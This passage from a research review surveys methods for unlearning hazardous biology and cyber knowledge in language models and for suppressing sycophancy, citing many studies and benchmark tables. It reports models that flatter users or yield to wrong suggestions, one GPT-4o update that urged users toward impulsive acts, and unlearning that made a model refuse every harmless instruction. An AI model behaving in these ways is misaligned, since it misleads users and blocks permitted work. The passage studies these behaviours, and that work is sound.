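Removing Zephyr's knowledge of law also removed most of its knowledge of jurisprudence. Removing physics barely affected mathematics, but this is weaker evidence of precision than it seems. Zephyr had scored only about ten points above chance in mathematics, so its score had little room to fall, and the team had left most equations out of the physics text.

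How much damage unlearning appears to do depends on which subjects are labelled as ones to keep. Li and colleagues chose to unlearn "international law" and "professional law" and to keep "jurisprudence", but most people would call jurisprudence a part of law. Someone who wanted a model with no knowledge of law might welcome the loss of jurisprudence.

### Two decisions about the boundary

Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions but didn't try to make a model unlearn chemistry. They were unsure whether the reduction in risk would outweigh the harm to the model's general capabilities.

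They have similar doubts about cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need mostly the same knowledge. They think biology is the best candidate for unlearning because some of the knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is of little use in developing countermeasures. For dual-use knowledge, they suggest giving approved users the original model.

The other decision was to use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects, as the retain set. The team had collected general biology papers and ordinary programming text to protect knowledge close to the target, but the method worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because training on similar text made the model relearn the target knowledge. Using Wikitext made the removal cleaner but left very little text to protect introductory virology. Li and colleagues say that, with Wikitext, the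 method can't determine exactly what to keep, and they regard the loss of virology and computer security knowledge as a sign that it "unlearns too much".

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, measured what happens with the other choice. They ran RMU on Zephyr with each kind of retain set:

| | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
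| Original model | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU, Wikitext as retain set | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| RMU, retain set from the same field | 44.8 | 51.9 |

When the retain set used text from the same field as the forget set, RMU removed much less hazardous knowledge and did more damage to other knowledge. The weaker removal makes sense because the two sets share many words, and the two losses pull those words in opposite directions. The greater damage is more surprising, but it probably occurred because a retain set containing only biology and computing doesn't preserve knowledge of history or law.

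Chen and colleagues propose a method that checks which activations respond more strongly to the forget set than to the retain set, then mainly alters those. With the retain set from the same field, it lowered the WMDP average to 37.7% and kept MMLU at 52.5%. Both results are better than RMU's, but well short of what either method achieves with Wikitext. These two scores can't show whether the closer retain set preserved any knowledge of virology, which was the reason for using one.

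### Keeping the knowledge out of training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the target knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the pretraining text to try to keep models from acquiring that knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. First, a simple program searches every training document for key terms that a language model listed from 24,453 biology papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up about 92% of the corpus, and this takes very little computation. The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from other text. The classifier uses less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

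The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a final part with more scientific text. For a third, they used the same keyword filter but added the classifier in the final part, where it cleared almost half of the flagged documents and reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

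The filtered models lost most of the target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on general tests and no apparent net loss of capabilities outside biology. They replaced the removed documents with repeats of others, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. They acknowledge that removing so many documents could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

Deep Ignorance reports that always choosing the longest answer on the WMDP biology test scores 46%, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. To correct for this, the paper discards questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also uses a version of the test that never shows the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this version.

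The 46% also affects how we should read the results for CUT, because someone who knew no biology but noticed the pattern would easily beat the 29.3% Zephyr scored after unlearning. Unlearning seems to have removed more than biological facts, since the model could no longer make the educated guesses that a competent test-taker could make without knowing the subject. This fits the method, which scrambles all processing of text on the topic, including both recalling facts and comparing answer options.

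### Knowledge and the ability to use it

O'Brien and colleagues tested this difference more directly. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they did well when the abstract was in the prompt because they could still read a passage about viruses and find the right answer in it.

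The team also tried circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that makes activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. It had similarly small effects on general tests, but the treated models did badly even when the text they were given contained the answer. Both methods lower WMDP scores, but a biologist who wants help reading a paper could still use the filtered model despite its missing knowledge, and would get little help from the circuit-broken one.

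For security, the preference may be reversed, because an attacker can also supply a paper. O'Brien and colleagues treat the filtered models' reading ability as a weakness when anyone can download the weights. They see it as a possible advantage when a company controls access and can give trusted users a database of sensitive papers. Filtering held up much longer than circuit breaking when the team trained the models on hazardous text. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant passage.

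Earlier researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove capabilities that depend on specific knowledge but is a poor way to change propensities. Facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't guess them. Being rude requires no special information, so a model can learn it from almost any text.

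### Does lost virology count as damage?

Li and colleagues treat MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory, as a capability that unlearning should preserve. Accuracy on these questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9% after unlearning, and this drop is the main evidence for their conclusion that unlearning needs to become more precise.

O'Brien and colleagues measure retained knowledge with two sets of MMLU subjects. One contains the 53 subjects unrelated to biology. The other contains high school and college biology, which represent harmless biology that a model should keep. The team left virology and medical genetics out of both sets because they overlap too much with the topics in WMDP.

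A model could therefore lose all of its introductory virology without changing either of O'Brien and colleagues' scores. If they had assessed CUT on Zephyr, they would have recorded the 0.7-point loss in college biology but not the 29.5-point loss in virology. The removal would have looked precise, although it looks imprecise when virology is counted.

I don't think either team made a mistake. It would be odd to target knowledge of viruses and then object to a lower score on a test of it, and it is also reasonable to want a model that can tell a nursing student how influenza spreads. But when O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", the result depends on what counts as unrelated, and the two papers' headline results cover different lists of protected subjects. O'Brien and colleagues say openly that they don't attempt to specify where the boundary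 should lie and simply adopt WMDP as their target.

Both teams could have reported virology separately, as a contested capability, at no extra cost, because anyone who runs MMLU already has the score.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

When a filter misses hazardous documents, the model learns from them, and when it flags harmless ones, the model loses knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that O'Brien and colleagues' filter achieves only 44% precision when it catches 98% of the target, so 56% of what it flags is harmless. The keyword filter removed 8.42% of documents. If that rate held across the corpus, more than half of the removed documents, or 4.7% of all documents, would be harmless.

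Shilov and colleagues propose an alternative called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of the network for the target knowledge. In their main experiment, this is one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. They then handle text in three ways:

- When a text has the label "target", the whole network processes it, but training may only adjust the reserved weights.
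- When a text has the label "safe", training switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- When a text has no label, training proceeds normally and may adjust everything.

Setting the reserved weights to zero at the end removes whatever the model stored there. The rest of the network has already been trained to work without it.

Unlike filtering, this method can also remove what a model learns from unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in the target topic, they produce most of the useful signal for any text on it, so training mostly adjusts them even when the text is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this with small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights,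 the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. With the reserved weights, the leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic experiment, they trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which makes up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with two filters. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because articles on these subjects often contain some biology. The team measured how badly each finished model predicted text of each kind:

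| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Least removed | Best preserved | Better than with no filter |
| Strict filter | More removed | Worst preserved | Better than with no filter |
| Gradient masking | Most removed | In between | Slightly worse than with no filter |

The filtered models improved on other subjects because they spent the same amount of training on fewer topics. The strict filter removes medicine as a whole to exclude the biology within it. Gradient masking removed more biology than the strict filter did and kept more medicine, but it made the model slightly worse overall. An ordinary training run would reach the same general performance with about 5% less computation. Leike's measure of alignment tax as extra computation suits this loss well, although here the extra computation is for training rather than for answering.

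In this experiment, medicine and chemistry are the fields neighbouring the target, as virology was in Li and colleagues' work. Shilov and colleagues report them separately from the target and from all other fields.

The evidence is still limited. The largest model has 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards and too small for meaningful results on WMDP. A model may also predict text badly and still be able to do a task. Shilov and colleagues did check that the higher error was spread across biology text rather than coming from a few words with extreme error. They expect that their models, like the filtered ones, could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

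### How far the damage spreads

Unlearning researchers usually choose forget and retain sets that have little in common, which makes their methods look more precise than they are. Several newer studies test these methods on similar sets.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, took Wikipedia passages on ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They applied three unlearning methods to two open models. After each run, they measured the model's perplexity on the passages it was meant to forget, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about different topics. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text.

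In every combination of model and method, the damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on the other topics, but even there it never disappeared. Gradient ascent, a simple method that runs training in reverse on the forget set, caused the most damage. In this experiment it had no retain set. In Llama 3.1-8B, it multiplied average perplexity by 5.2 on the forget set, by 3.8 on the same topic and by 2.4 on different topics. The other two methods caused far less damage, but they also made the models forget far less, and none of their average multipliers on the forget set exceeded 1.65.

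Su and colleagues also asked Llama multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on different topics. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the gap between the same topic and different topics is much smaller. Perplexity may therefore exaggerate how much less removal harms distant topics, although this check covered only one model and one method.

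They also found that a developer can partly predict the damage before unlearning anything. They define a ratio for each pair of a forget set and a test set:

damage ratio = log(rise in perplexity on the test set) ÷ log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

Here "rise" means the perplexity afterwards divided by the perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means that the test set was unaffected, and a ratio of 1 means that it was affected as much as the target. The averages for gradient ascent on Llama correspond to roughly 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for different ones. Simple statistical models, using features such as the two sets' similarity in meaning and vocabulary, explained about 70% of the variation in this ratio on a topic not used to fit them. A developer could use such predictions to compare possible forget sets or to identify in advance which contested subjects are most at risk.

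*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) confirms the pattern in the model's activations. The closer a retained example's activations are to those of the forget set, the more the model's answer to it changes. The proposed remedy is to sample these close neighbours more often when training on the retain set. Li and colleagues did the opposite when they chose Wikitext. The remedy also has the problem that they and Chen and colleagues found, which is that the most vulnerable text is also the most likely to teach the model the target knowledge again.

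*BLUR* (2025) tests unlearned models on prompts that combine a question about the topic targeted for unlearning, such as Harry Potter, with a question the model should still answer. Models that appear successfully unlearned when they get the two kinds of question separately often fail on these combined prompts. This matters for hazardous knowledge because real requests rarely come with the dangerous and harmless parts separated.

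Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, go furthest in this direction by using the same concepts in both sets. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 dual-use concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. In each pair, one text uses the concept to cause harm and the other uses it constructively. They trained models on both kinds of text, applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half, and then scored the results:

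separation = average helpfulness on harmless requests − average harmfulness on harmful requests

All four methods, including RMU, reduced the model's memory of the harmful texts, but they fell well short of a model trained only on the harmless half. The results for gradient ascent on a small Qwen model show why. The similarity between its answers and the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.12 for harmful requests. For harmless requests it fell from 0.70 to 0.09, even though the method also trained the model on the harmless texts. That is lower than the 0.18 the model scored on harmless requests before it had seen any of this material.

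A model that knew everything about hacking but refused every harmful request would score very well on separation, so separation isn't quite a measure of removal. Kale and Harris want a model that responds differently depending on the user's purpose, which is a disposition. If the harmful and harmless uses of a concept need the same knowledge, no method can remove the capability for one and keep it for the other, and low scores on ConceptGuard may partly reflect that. Kale and Harris also found that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method, which fits this explanation.

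### Side effects on truthfulness and refusal

Besides the losses of knowledge described so far, unlearning can change how a model behaves on requests unrelated to the target. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond forgetting* by replacing RMU's random direction with a meaningful one.

Earlier research found that some concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Dang and colleagues located a direction for truthfulness by training a simple classifier to tell the activations of true answers from those of false ones. They then unlearned WMDP's topics by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text along that direction, with Wikitext as the retain set. They did the same with a direction for refusal.

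| | Original | Random direction | Meaningful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B, truthfulness** | | | |
| WMDP | 54.4 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| MMLU | 58.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| **Llama 3 8B, refusal** | | | |
| WMDP | 58.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Harmless instructions refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

The Llama model with the refusal direction refused every harmless instruction in the test. Its WMDP score fell as intended, and its MMLU score was only 0.2 points lower than with a random direction. A developer who checked only these two benchmarks, as much of the research on unlearning does, would approve a model that was useless as an assistant. Dang and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, a crude method, but a change in the refusal rate from 4% to 100% is too large for that to matter.

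Side effects can also be welcome, as with Zephyr's higher score on TruthfulQA. But that score fell to 26.1% when Dang and colleagues used the same technique in reverse, removing the truthfulness direction from the activations on hazardous text. Someone could make a model less truthful, or less inclined to refuse harmful requests, while appearing to make it safer.

Random directions usually had small effects, and Dang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any particular concept. For a vector u of length 1, drawn so that all directions are equally likely, and a concept direction w in d dimensions, they prove that

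probability that |u·w| ≤ ε is at least 1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

as long as ε isn't too small. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of an overlap greater than 0.05 is at most about 1.2%.

This guarantee doesn't quite cover RMU as Li and colleagues describe it. They draw each number in u from between 0 and 1, so none is negative, and any two such vectors point in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. RMU's "random" directions therefore all come from one corner of the space. A concept that lay in that corner would be affected every time, though nothing suggests that truthfulness or refusal lies there.

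A random direction can also harm a model even if it matches no concept. In one of Dang and colleagues' runs, Mistral-7B labelled reviews as positive or negative. Before unlearning, it gave a usable label for every positive review, but after unlearning with a random direction, it gave neither label for 93% of them. A separate run with a random direction barely affected the model's performance on negative reviews. Such damage would be easy to miss, because hardly anyone who removes knowledge of viruses from a model thinks to check whether it can still classify reviews.

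## Suppressing sycophancy without losing the skills it uses

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. It is a disposition, so a developer can suppress it without removing any ability. But it relies on abilities that have other uses, and training against it can weaken those too.

Suppose a student working on a bridge problem writes, "I got 12 kilonewtons, and I'm pretty sure that's right." The answer is wrong, and a sycophantic model confirms it. This behaviour has three steps:

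1. inferring that the student believes the answer is 12
2. predicting that agreement would please the student
3. choosing to agree instead of telling the truth

A good tutor also infers what the student believes, because correcting a misconception requires knowing what it is. Predicting how the student will react helps the tutor phrase the correction tactfully. And if the student is right and the model is wrong, the model has to recognise what the student believes before it can use that information. The only clear target for suppression is the choice to please the student at the expense of the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that training should stop rewarding models for pleasing users when this compromises the truth, but shouldn't remove supportive behaviour.

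Being good at understanding users may make a model more sycophantic. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, asked Google's PaLM models for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research after a user had stated a view. Going from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10.0%. They suggest this may be because larger models are better at identifying which answer matches the user's opinion. If so, a developer could lower a model's sycophancy score by making it worse at understanding users, which would also make it a worse tutor.

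In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) conclude that sycophancy on factual questions is mostly a failure to weigh evidence, in which models give too much weight to a user's bare assertion. They told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's wrong suggestion swayed the models about equally in both cases, which suggests that they weren't trying to please the user. The models also followed false claims attributed to experts and textbooks, and did so more often than they followed the user. If they are right about the cause, the skill most at risk from suppressing this kind of sycophancy is the ability to update on new information.

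### What a model loses by ignoring its users

Suppose a model answers 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, and users suggest an answer that is right half the time, on easy and hard questions alike. The model could respond to suggestions in three ways:

| | Accuracy when the suggestion is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the suggestion | 100% | 0% | 50% |
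| Ignores it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Weighs it | 85% | 62% | 73.5% |

A model that weighs users' suggestions gains 15 points when users are right and loses 8 when they are wrong, so its overall gain is (15 − 8)/2, or 3.5 points, if the two cases are equally common. Training that removes all deference stops the harm from wrong suggestions, but it also removes this useful skill and the 3.5-point gain.

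Many sycophancy tests use only wrong suggestions. On such a test, the model that ignores users scores 70% and the one that weighs suggestions scores 62%, so the model that is less accurate overall looks better. Weighing suggestions gains 15 percentage points when they are right and loses 8 when they are wrong, so ignoring users would be better if fewer than about 35% (8/23) of their suggestions were right.

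The gain also depends on the model being less confident on questions it is more likely to get wrong. If it were 70% confident in every answer, it should never switch to the suggestion of a user who is right only half the time. It does better by switching mainly on questions where it would otherwise be guessing.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured a similar trade-off on small open models. After each answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This gives the model no new information, but it can still prompt the model to find its own mistake. If a is the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

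change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B started at 66% on MMLU. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% and corrected 12.3%, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who counted only abandoned answers would think the longer replies had made the model worse.

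Large commercial models vary in the same way. Shapira and colleagues had either a user or a source described as trustworthy contradict a model's answer. On half the questions, the model was initially wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting 21% of users' suggestions compared with 78%, but it also adopted only 27% of the trustworthy sources' suggestions, compared with 98%. Part of this difference could come from Opus 5 being more confident in its answers. But that can't explain why deference to users and to reliable sources fell together (with a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models) when the researchers kept the model the same and added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only users.

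### Training on synthetic examples

Wei and colleagues wrote training examples in which the user's opinion had nothing to do with the truth. They turned labelled data from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. An invented professor then agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the correct response depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers discarded claims that the model couldn't judge correctly on its own, since training on them might teach it to answer at random. They mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps.

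The trained models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Before training, the models had also agreed with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user did. After training, all but the smallest model rejected these sums almost every time. The smallest model always agreed with the sums, even when the user gave no opinion.

In this training data, ignoring the user is the best policy because the professor's opinion is uninformative and the model already knows every answer. Real users' opinions carry information, especially about things the model doesn't know, so a model that applies the same policy to them will reject good corrections.

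*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this overcorrection by taking 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and adding, "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure." The table shows how often each model accepted this correction and how accurate it was on other questions where the user asserted something false.

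| | Mistral-7B, accuracy despite false claims | Mistral-7B, corrections accepted | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy despite false claims | Qwen2.5-7B, corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9.3 | 60.9 | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Synthetic examples | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| Reward for correct final answers | 31.4 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART, which also rewards useful reasoning steps | 42.6 | 64.8 | 50.3 | 79.6 |

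The models trained on synthetic examples rejected most of the valid corrections. The comparison has no untreated model, so it doesn't show exactly how much of this the training caused. The closest substitute is the models given a step-by-step prompt, which doesn't change their weights. They accepted far more of the corrections, but they also deferred to almost anything, so the two measures need to be interpreted together.

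Beigi and colleagues' own method, SMART, did best on both measures. It searches many possible lines of reasoning and rewards each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. They report only minor losses in programming, mathematics and general knowledge. So resisting false claims and accepting true ones don't have to conflict, at least when the training rewards working out which claims are true.

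Consistency training chooses examples differently. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers asked a model a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user said they preferred a wrong option. Training on the model's own fresh answers avoids one source of unwanted damage, because answers from an older, weaker model can pass on that model's limitations. The researchers measured sycophancy on MMLU questions with an inserted suggestion and capability on the same questions without one. A model that ignored every user suggestion would do well on both tests, and neither would detect the 3.5-point loss in the example above.

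### Changing what training rewards

Rewards can also cause sycophancy. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

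Reinforcement learning at OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

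Before the launch, tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness went well, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the model because users had responded well. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

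If OpenAI had kept judging the model by users' approval, withdrawing the update would probably have looked like an alignment tax, even though OpenAI meant to remove the flattery. Restoring the old version presumably also undid any benefits from the changes to memory and data, but OpenAI gives no figures for that loss or for how much more sycophantic the update was.

Developers can also change the reward to discourage sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method by Papadatos and Freedman, who trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and used its output to adjust the reward. Sampling multiple answers and keeping the one with the highest adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic. However, a classifier might respond to agreement in general and penalise a model for agreeing with users who are right.

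In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured that kind of side effect for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely, without training a separate reward model. In one version, the better response always stuck to a correct answer under pressure from the user. The other version added cases in which the model was wrong and should change its answer after reading a note containing evidence. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions. "Yielding" means giving up a right answer under pressure, and "updating" means correcting a wrong one after seeing evidence.

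| Questions | Yielding, pressure cases only | Updating, pressure cases only | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only on pressure cases made the model much worse at using evidence in fact-checking and algebra, and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 7.1 points in fact-checking and 5.7 in algebra. Training on both kinds of example avoided these losses, but the model yielded to pressure in algebra more often than before. The combined training improved both behaviours on the other three sets of questions.

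The results varied among models. For Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to pressure before training, the combined training improved both behaviours on only one of the four sets. Training it only on pressure cases made it yield more on every set. A developer whose model already resists pressure may therefore gain little from this method and could make the model worse.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) likewise finds that training only on resistance destroys a model's ability to accept correct persuasion, and that balanced training gives the best overall accuracy. Training only on agreement can cause the opposite problem. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too.

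### Changing a few components

A developer can try to limit the damage by training only the parts of a network that produce the sycophancy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, looked for these parts among the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They ran a model on a challenge such as "I don't think that is true, are you sure?", then replaced one head's output with its output on a friendlier version of the sentence. A head mattered if this made the model less likely to apologise. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

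The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to keep its right answers and revise its wrong ones when challenged. They compared training the whole network with training only the 64 most important heads. They also tried LoRA, a common technique that trains a small number of added weights spread across the network. GSM8K tests school mathematics and StrategyQA tests multi-step reasoning.

| | Original | Whole network | 64 heads | LoRA |
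|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept when challenged | 18.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K | 33.9 | 25.3 | 35.5 | 37.9 |
| StrategyQA | 64.2 | 60.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

Fine-tuning the whole network lowered the mathematics score by 8.6 points but changed the MMLU score by only 0.05 points. Mistral-7B lost more, with its StrategyQA score falling from 65.8% to 8.2% after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only a few heads avoided nearly all of this damage.

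LoRA spread its changes across the network and preserved mathematics at least as well, so the other abilities probably survived because training changed the model less, not because it targeted the right heads. Choosing the heads mattered more for reducing sycophancy. When 64 random heads were trained, the model kept 74% of its right answers when challenged, compared with 87% for the chosen heads.

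This training barely changed other kinds of sycophancy. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the original model matched the user's stated view 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the model with 64 retrained heads.

Shapira and colleagues made an even smaller change, setting 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero. They chose weights whose removal would make sycophantic answers less likely, and left alone those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They compared this with a prompt telling the model not to be too agreeable, and with steering, which adjusts activations while the model answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and HumanEval+ tests programming.

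| | Original | 1,000 weights removed | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to the user | 57.4 | 37.5 | 21.8 | 55.0 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 57.7 | 35.9 | 45.0 |
| TriviaQA | 62.4 | 61.6 | 37.2 | 21.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 64.0 | 64.6 | 59.1 | 62.8 |

The prompt reduced sycophancy most, but it lowered the MMLU score by 21 points while it was in use. Steering had almost no benefit and did considerable damage, though much less to a Qwen model. Removing the weights looks like the ideal intervention because it reduced yielding by a third with no clear loss on these tests.

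But it had also made the model worse at learning from reliable sources. The researchers took cases where the model was initially wrong and measured how far a source's correct answer moved it, in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p). The average shift towards the correct answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86. If a model initially gave the right answer a 5% chance, a shift of 6.14 would raise that to 96%, while a shift of 2.86 would raise it to only 48%.

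This resembles the problem with retain sets in unlearning. The examples the researchers used to protect other abilities included none in which a model updates on a reliable source, and this was the ability that suffered. When they repeated the selection using only cases of updating on reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights matched the original selection. A selection based on factual recall shared only 1%. The overlap helps explain why both behaviours declined, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable, because Ma and colleagues' combined training and SMART both improved one without sacrificing the other.

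### Steering along a direction

Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the activations h at one layer while the model is answering:

new h = h + αv

The developer chooses the strength α, and setting it to zero restores the original model. The hard part is finding a v that affects sycophancy and little else.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed the steering vector v in the usual way, as the average activation before the model disagrees minus the average before it agrees. To identify sycophancy, he presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs, and also that dogs are better than cats, is going along with the user. Steering reduced this kind of agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test using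 only false or debatable statements would have missed that loss.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found more precise directions by treating sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise as separate behaviours. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99), but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in either of the other two averaged 1.0 points.

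These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a developer can remove sycophancy without side effects. The unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in the main test, so the researchers steered it to be more sycophantic, not less. They also used only questions the model could already answer, so "genuine agreement" here means confirming something the model knows. The test therefore can't show whether steering would stop the model from learning from a user who knows more.

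Other results suggest that steering has most trouble separating yielding to pressure from updating on evidence. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of around 0.6. Removing their shared part increased the number of steering settings that improved updating without increasing yielding, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B to stop it abandoning right answers, the rate at which it did so fell from 6.1% to zero, but its rate of correcting wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. These models had no room to reason before answering, and Lee found that this links the two behaviours more closely.

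Lee also tried steering only when a classifier predicted that the model's first answer was right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9. Much of the potential benefit therefore depends on how accurately the classifier predicts when the model is right.

Researchers can also reuse directions made for other purposes. The 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* automated the search for directions that correspond to character traits, including sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) instead uses existing directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy direction on a Gemma model and 98% on a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge directions introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but so few questions could easily miss a loss like the one on TriviaQA,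 and the researchers didn't test general capabilities.

### Tact, teaching and reading the user

Most of these experiments concern factual answers, but people also want a model to be tactful. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warmer. Their instructions were to make replies more empathetic, reassuring and validating of users' feelings while preserving every factual detail, but the trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. Warmth and honesty are compatible in principle, but training on one can evidently affect the other.

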